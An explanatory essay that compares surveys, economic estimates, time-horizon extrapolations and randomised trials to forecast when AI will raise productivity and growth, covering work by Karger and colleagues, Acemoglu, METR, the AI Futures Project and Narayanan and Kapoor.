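*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of five groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, on how AI would affect the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished. Only two of the economists came from a list of well-known names that included Nobel laureates.

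All participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, similar to those LEAP used. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. The moderate scenario includes robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

In the scenarios, an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not anyone was using it. Participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for actual progress. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

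They also forecast annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years leading up to 2030 and to 2050. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in these median forecasts:

| Group | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2030, if progress is rapid | To 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
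| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

US growth averaged 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, and the economists forecast that this would barely change, even though they saw a 61% chance of at least moderate progress in AI. Their main explanation was that earlier technologies had spread slowly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

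Their forecast of steady 2.5% growth is less cautious than it looks, because other forecasters expect growth to slow. Of nine forecasts for 2025–2029 by government agencies, international bodies and private firms, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two that extended to 2050 put growth at 1.3% and 1.6% by then, about a percentage point lower than 2.5%, though AI may not explain the whole difference.

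If AI progress is rapid, experts expect annual growth of around 4%, close to the US average of 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. The economy of 2050 would then be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, based on their figures. In this scenario, they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

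### Separating what AI can do from what it changes

The last two columns contain conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if something else happens first. A forecaster's overall expectation is the average of their conditional ones, weighted by how likely they think each condition is:

overall growth = p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise)

where p is the chance of rapid progress. For the economists' 2050 figures, 2.5% = 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × (growth otherwise), so they expect about 2.3% without rapid progress. This is only approximate, because group medians do not have to add up in the way that one person's forecasts do.

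Under this formula, economists' overall forecasts can differ more because of the growth they expect under rapid progress than because of p. The middle half of the economists put p between 7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the overall forecast by 0.13 × 1.2, or about 0.15 percentage points. Now suppose two economists agree about the technology, both putting p at 14%, but one expects growth of 2.5% under rapid progress and the other expects 6%. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.14 × 3.5, or about 0.5 points.

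Karger and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation with the experts' whole distributions. They found that the experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that forecasters largely agree on the economics but disagree about whether the capabilities will come.

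The result may overstate how much the growth forecasts depend on views about the economy, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the forecasts run to 2050. A participant who expects AI to overtake people in 2036 has to count that future as slow or moderate progress. Their growth forecast for 2050 then partly reflects their view of AI's capabilities after 2030, but the calculation treats this as a view about the economy.

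The distinction can matter a great deal when a person says "twenty years". Suppose an economist shares the median economist's expectations and will call AI useful once US growth has averaged 3% for five years. This economist expects AI to pass that test by 2030 if progress is rapid, but the economist's overall forecast is that AI will still not have passed it by 2050. "Twenty years" could be a compromise between about four years and more than twenty-four.

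It helps to ask someone who forecasts twenty years both when AI will be able to do the work and how long the economy will then take to respond. If they expect the economy's response to take up most of the twenty years, an impressive new model should hardly change their date, but evidence that companies are getting more output from the models they already have should bring it forward.

### Acemoglu's low estimate of 2024

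The best-known sceptical figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity. This is the part of economic growth that more workers and more equipment cannot explain. The method multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain = share of the economy's work that AI takes on × average cost saving on that work

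The estimate is so low because it multiplies a small share of work by a modest saving. To use round numbers chosen to match it, if AI takes on 5% of all work within ten years and does it 14% more cheaply, the gain is 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7% over the decade. Papers that convert the estimate to GDP also get small numbers. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) gives 0.9% over ten years, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a midpoint of 1.25%. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast 7% for the world economy over ten years.

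According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu thought most of the tasks then exposed to AI were low in value, impossible to automate reliably, or both. Other economists also started from tasks or sectors but estimated much larger gains. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks companies could profitably automate and how quickly they adopted AI. The top of that range is almost 19 times Acemoglu's figure. The method multiplies the amount of work AI takes on by the saving on that work, so assuming four times the work and twice the saving gives eight times the gain.

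A different objection, from *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), is that frameworks that use this multiplication treat AI as a single change in how the economy produces things, and so miss its gradual effect on what people collectively know. AI might add to that knowledge, or people might stop maintaining it.

Acemoglu's estimate makes most sense as a conditional forecast, which assumes that AI remains about as capable and as widely used as seemed realistic in 2024. Karger and colleagues similarly describe the sceptics and the optimists as partly reconcilable, since both groups share much of their theory but apply it to different AI capabilities. The economists they surveyed, about two years after Acemoglu's estimate, expected annual growth in total factor productivity to rise from about 1% in 2025 to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If AI caused all of the rise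 between 2025 and 2030, its contribution would be about three times Acemoglu's estimate.

### Executives who have seen little and expect more

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked executives only about their own firms, because they know these better than outside economists do, and added up the answers.

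AI was already in use at 69% of the firms, but more than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. These totals include firms that didn't use AI, but even if every firm reporting a productivity effect was an AI user, only about one user in six reported one (11% out of 69%).

AI can save workers time without raising sales per employee. The doctors in Singapore who saved 48 seconds per consultation saw no more patients, so their clinic would have reported no gain on this measure. An executive who judges AI by sales per employee applies a stricter test than whether a tool is worth using.

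The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and US executives expected 2.25%. The 1.4% average combines 0.8% more output with 0.7% fewer employees, so about half of the gain would come from doing the same work with fewer people. The job losses would total about 1.75 million across the four countries by 2028. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the executives' average covers all four countries.

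Executives decide how many people to hire, so their answers partly describe their own plans. Employees' answers are shaped by seeing more of the work that a tool leaves undone.

It is unclear why AI should bring gains over the next three years that it did not bring over the last three. AI tools have improved, and companies may need time to reorganise around them. The executives may also be repeating what they hear about AI, since they used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Their forecast is modest, at less than half a percentage point of productivity a year. But the 0.8% of extra output they expect in three years is nearly as much as the 0.9% of GDP that Acemoglu's estimate implied for ten.

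### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full study, adds the averages and the growth figures.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
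|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

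The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, and the polling company weighted it to resemble the adult population. Anthropic did not weight its internal staff poll and does not treat the answers as a company forecast. The questions about work concern what AI could do, so a worker who thinks it could do 80% of their job by 2030 may not expect their employer to let it.

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row, which nobody in either group forecast, from each person's beliefs about what AI can do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much time it saves and how long displaced workers need to find a new occupation. They put these answers into an economic model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can speed up a task, take it over or leave it alone,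 and new tasks can appear.

According to the model in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), if AI is used for 4% of tasks by 2030, GDP will be 1.6% larger than without it. The gain is 8.3% at 12% of tasks and 32% at nearly a third. Annual growth reaches 15% in the last scenario, so the median staff member's answers imply something beyond the most extreme case that Anthropic's economists described. Acemoglu was among the outside economists who commented on a draft of the model, without being asked to endorse it. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others felt that the mildest one understated what the data already show.

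According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas rule out double-digit growth within the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year, which is slightly less than the staff's answers imply.

The public's 5.4% is surprising too, because the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4% when asked about growth directly. The surveys took place months apart with different samples, and one figure is a five-year average while the other is for 2030 alone, but these differences probably do not explain why one figure is more than twice the other. People who forecast growth tend to start from past growth and allow for recessions and political trouble, whereas Anthropic's model starts from tasks and leaves out recessions and political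 trouble. As with the two framings in ESPAI, neither figure is clearly the respondents' real opinion.

### Why the staff expect so much more

One possible explanation is that Anthropic's staff know something other people do not. They work with the company's most advanced systems every day and report larger time savings, and beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in implied growth. Park notes that the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, so the explanation cannot be simply that the public underrates today's AI. The staff also do not seem to have a different theory of the labour market, since Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong.

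The staff and US workers do different jobs, however. In Anthropic's model, about 62% of US workers do knowledge work, and most of the others do things such as wiring houses or bathing patients. If AI could cover 75% of every knowledge worker's hours, as the staff expect for themselves, and none of anyone else's, the average for all workers would be 0.62 × 75%, or about 47%. Under these rough assumptions, the mix of jobs would account for 28 of the 47 percentage points between the staff's average and that of US workers. It would not explain the answers about Nobel-level discoveries, which don't concern the respondent's own job.

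The staff also chose to work at an AI company, so selection probably affects their answers, as it does in surveys of AI researchers. The company's customers show a similar effect. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that their estimate for the present is higher than the average US worker's for 2030. Using Claude may have raised their expectations, or they may have adopted it because it suited their work. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees these questions on their first day and again a year later.

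The staff also have an interest in AI's success, since their employer sells it. This may make them more willing to believe in it, but it doesn't fully explain their answers. It is uncomfortable to say that a machine could soon do four fifths of one's job, and the staff gain nothing obvious from saying so in an internal poll. Other workers, like the professionals on the Delphi panels, have an interest in the opposite answer.

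None of these explanations shows who is right. If the staff's advantage is mostly knowledge, other people should move towards their view as they gain experience with better models. When the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the results had moved slightly in that direction. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, but the median growth rate implied by their answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

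### A discovery that is ten years away

Scientists who use AI are optimistic about their own fields. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan that OpenAI runs for researchers. In the accompanying survey, respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and estimated how AI would change that time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 97.6% of the 250 respondents expected the discovery to come sooner.

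One strength of this question is that it fixes the starting point and asks only about the difference AI makes. But the 97.6% includes anyone who expects to save time, whether a month or nine years. The respondents had also all signed up for ChatGPT, so scientists who found it useless would be missing from the sample. The figure measures respondents' expectations and is not evidence that discoveries have already sped up.

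The parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit how much sooner the discovery comes. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. A ten-year project might consist of four years of reading, analysis and writing and six years of experiments, with no overlap. If AI made the reading, analysis and writing four times as fast, the project would take 1 + 6 = 7 years. Even if they took no time, it would still take six.

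Scientists already report delays of this kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. Such a scientist could say that AI has been useful for years and still expect the next important discovery to wait for laboratory testing.

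## Models that turn a trend into a date

To forecast a date from a trend, a modeller chooses a measure of what AI can do, estimates how fast it has been growing, sets the level that would count as useful, and extends the growth until it reaches that level. The resulting date is easier to check than a survey answer of "2035", which the respondent does not have to explain. It follows from stated assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the date.

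### From a time horizon to a date

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve:

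chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, give a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Suppose a company will call AI useful once it can complete projects that take a person a month. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a month has 167. The lead time is

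lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The threshold is 6.2 times the current horizon, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the company would wait a little over 9 months, until about September 2027. At METR's original estimate of 7 months per doubling, it would wait a little over 18 months, until about June 2028.

The company may want AI to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was a little over one hour. METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, some of which would narrow this tenfold gap to between threefold and fourfold. The table assumes a fivefold gap, which puts today's 80% horizon at 5.4 hours.

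| Length of task and success rate | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One month, 80% | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| One year, 50% | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One year, 80% | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| Three years, 80% | 10.1 | December 2029 | October 2032 |

The last threshold requires a higher success rate than the first, on tasks 36 times as long, yet at the faster pace it comes only 27 months later. Because growth is exponential, forecasters can disagree widely about the threshold and still arrive at similar dates.

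All of these dates are much less than twenty years away. For AI to take twenty years to reach 80% success on year-long tasks, the horizon would have to double only every 28 months, nearly eight times more slowly than it does now. Someone who expects useful AI to take twenty years must therefore believe either that the trend will slow drastically or that the horizon is a poor measure of usefulness.

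### How reliable the trend is

An error in the measured horizon changes the forecast date less than an error in the horizon's growth rate. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the date moves later by one doubling time, or 3.6 months, but if the true doubling time is twice the measured one, the time remaining until that date doubles.

In March 2026, METR's horizon estimates often had a margin of error of a factor of two in either direction. Its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a few tasks can make a large difference. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7.

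The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such errors, including in the times METR estimated because nobody finished the task. A systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of growth at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

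The doubling time has changed over the years. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep up that pace once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. Growth was then about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

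A single new model can make the trend look faster than it is. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

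Some doublings of task length also add more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A trend fitted to progress between 2 and 30 minutes could therefore overestimate how quickly models will advance to longer tasks. But the similar difficulty of tasks in that range would not explain the most recent growth, since the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

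Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, so an AI system might at some point need few new skills to handle much longer tasks. If every doubling took 3.6 months, AI would reach year-long tasks at 80% success in 31 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, AI would get there in 21 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 36. If each took 10% longer, it would take 45 months. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity, but a small change in the doubling time is hard to detect before it has had a large effect.

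### When a long task is useful work

No single success rate marks the point at which AI becomes worth using. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, the AI succeeds with probability p, checking its output takes c hours, and failed output is worthless. Then, on average,

hours saved = p × T − c

If an AI system has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, a company that can check the result in 3 hours saves 10.5 hours per task on average. If checking takes 15 hours, the company loses 1.5 hours on average. A system that fails half the time can therefore be useful for software with automatic tests, but even a 90% success rate may be useless if checking takes as long as doing the work. This calculation leaves out the harm from undetected errors, which matters more in a hospital than on a test server.

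METR mostly measures work that is easy to check, because a computer has to score the result. It warns that real work is messier, and that agents do much worse when people judge their output as a whole. Its human testers also start each task without background knowledge, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, not someone who knows the project.

A 50% success rate can understate how useful an agent is to an experienced user. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns to tell these tasks apart can delegate the ones it always completes and do the ones it always fails.

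METR's November report also covers work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they support the view that results on checkable tasks overstate what AI can do.

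Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument using data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation of METR's measure implied that the best models on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

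Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success, not 80%. The 5.4 hours assumed in the table is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would trail METR's tasks by about 17 months at the current pace. Naam also found that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in the extrapolations. If this continues, it matters much more than a constant gap, because every date in the table is too early for ordinary research work and the error will keep growing. But a few months is a short time to measure a trend, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

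### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is a far higher standard than usefulness, because the AI must be so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

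The model projects the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces those improvements. The date depends on how much effective compute an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) sets that amount in three ways.

The original method used METR's time horizon, and the forecasters who used it now say that it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will double faster over time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one. He did so because Opus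 4.6 impressed him so much, not because anyone had measured what an automated coder needs.

The way they prefer starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the factor minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that the factor is 2 now, that the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20:

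lead time = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The present speed-up matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. The date is spring 2030 with a starting speed-up of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with 4. Small measurement errors matter when the speed-up is close to 1, because going from 1.04 to 1.08 counts as a full doubling.

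The third method uses AI companies' revenue. Its advantage is that paying customers decide what AI is worth to them, although some may be paying for tools they only hope will become useful. All three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the assumptions for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts.

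Each of them then made an overall forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, assuming that companies go as fast as technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

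These three forecasters work together, define the event in the same way and share a model. Their medians are within about two years of each other, but the dates by which they give the event a 90% chance of having happened are up to 40 years apart. All three are known for predicting early dates, yet Lifland gives a 10% chance that an automated coder is still more than four decades away.

Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than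 a 4% chance. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and have the world's best human team. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason for this large revision is one report that outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, uses only the simulated futures that match METR's finding,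 so it still relies on the rest of the same model. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### Why broad effects could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor start with what happens outside the AI companies. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting those applications, which all happen at different speeds. Organisations then have to change how they work to get the full benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will happen "over decades".

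This model adds up delays, while a trend model projects a capability that keeps doubling. As an invented example, suppose AI becomes able to do some kind of work at the end of 2028. Developers then need three years to build a reliable product, half of all organisations adopt it over the next seven, and they need another eight to reorganise around it. The benefits arrive at the end of 2046, about twenty years from now. If the capability came a year earlier, the benefits would arrive at the end of 2045. Doubling the time horizon hardly changes this date, because most of the wait comes after AI can do the work.

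Electrification is the usual example. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This change required new buildings, equipment and habits, which helps explain why the productivity gains took decades.

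Generative AI has spread far faster than electric motors did, since most people already had the computers and internet connections they needed. This would be strong evidence against the forecast of decades if adoption were the main delay. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in a September 2025 guide to their argument, distinguish instant access to a tool from meaningful integration. Evidence from hospitals supports them, since AI scribes have spread quickly there but many clinicians make little use of them. Fast adoption has shortened one delay, but it is too early to tell how long reorganisation will take.

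The argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where errors are dangerous and regulators move slowly, and weakest in software, where programmers can easily test AI's output and need nobody's permission to change how they work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". AI companies face even fewer obstacles, because they can use their own systems before anyone else. An AI company could therefore have an automated coder in 2028 while most hospitals wait until the 2040s for the full benefit of AI.

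Critics doubt that electricity is the right comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, train the staff, and help start new companies with no old habits to change. It still could not give itself a medical licence or decide who pays when it makes a mistake. The length of the delays therefore depends on how much of the time goes to work that AI could do, and how much goes to waiting for people to agree.

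The two camps are closer than their dates suggest. In a joint statement in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until something like strong artificial general intelligence exists, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about whether it will arrive soon. In November 2026, Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, while the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

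### Observations that would favour one side

Higher benchmark scores will not settle the dispute. The research group Epoch AI points out that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, an entrepreneur who has argued that such AI is several decades away. In its analysis of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

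The two sides do make different predictions about other things:

| Assumption | Evidence for an early date | Evidence for a late date |
|---|---|---|
| The time horizon keeps growing at its present pace | METR still finds doublings of about four months on tasks that take people weeks | Doublings take a year or more, even though spending continues to rise |
| Skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work | Horizons on companies' own work grow as fast as METR's | The gap that Naam describes keeps widening |
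| AI speeds up AI research | Progress accelerates at several companies, and outsiders can inspect the evidence | Programmers work much faster, but better models arrive no sooner |
| Organisations can change quickly | Output per worker rises within a year or two of adoption | Most firms use AI for years and report no gain |

Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results should make forecasters reconsider. Forecasters who expect late dates should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks unaided or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Two weeks is 80 working hours, which the 50% horizon will reach by about May 2027 if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasters who expect early dates should reconsider if the horizon is still near 27 hours at the end of 2027.

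Researchers could test the argument about slow organisations by comparing companies founded after 2025 with older ones in the same business. If the new companies produce much more per worker with the same models, old habits are causing the delay, which will last until the older companies change or lose their customers. If both gain equally little, the models are probably not yet good enough at the work.

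## Trials and usage data on whether AI already helps

Forecasts are unnecessary for kinds of work where AI is already useful. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested whether it was by timing people doing the same work with and without AI, judging whole projects that AI did by itself, and asking workers how much they used it. The results still disagreed on whether AI was useful yet.

### Developers who were slower with AI

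METR ran a randomised trial of AI in everyday programming between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers it recruited regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

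The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Listing the tasks first mattered because AI can raise other measures of output, such as lines of code, without getting more work done.

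Before each coin flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 AI experts and offered them money for an accurate prediction of the result. These are the forecasts and the result for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI experts' forecast | 62 |
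| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial is reasonable evidence that AI slowed them down, but the interval is too wide to give a precise estimate of how much.

The developers' mistaken belief that AI had made them 20% faster is harder to explain than their forecasts, because they still held it after using the tools for dozens of hours. They were quite good at judging which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they then had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of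 the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was faster.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result because the developers knew their code extremely well, which left little for an AI model to add. The same tools might have helped a newcomer or someone starting a small project. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Experts in early 2025 could therefore disagree about whether AI was already useful and both be correct, if one worked on mature software and the other on quick prototypes.

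### Why the trial became harder to repeat

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

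Some refused to join the experiment for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the other five, so it saves 25% of the 100 hours. If the developer holds back four of the tasks AI speeds up, the experiment covers only 60 hours of work, of which AI saves 5, or about 8%.

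METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Timing the work had become difficult too, because developers would start something else while an AI agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

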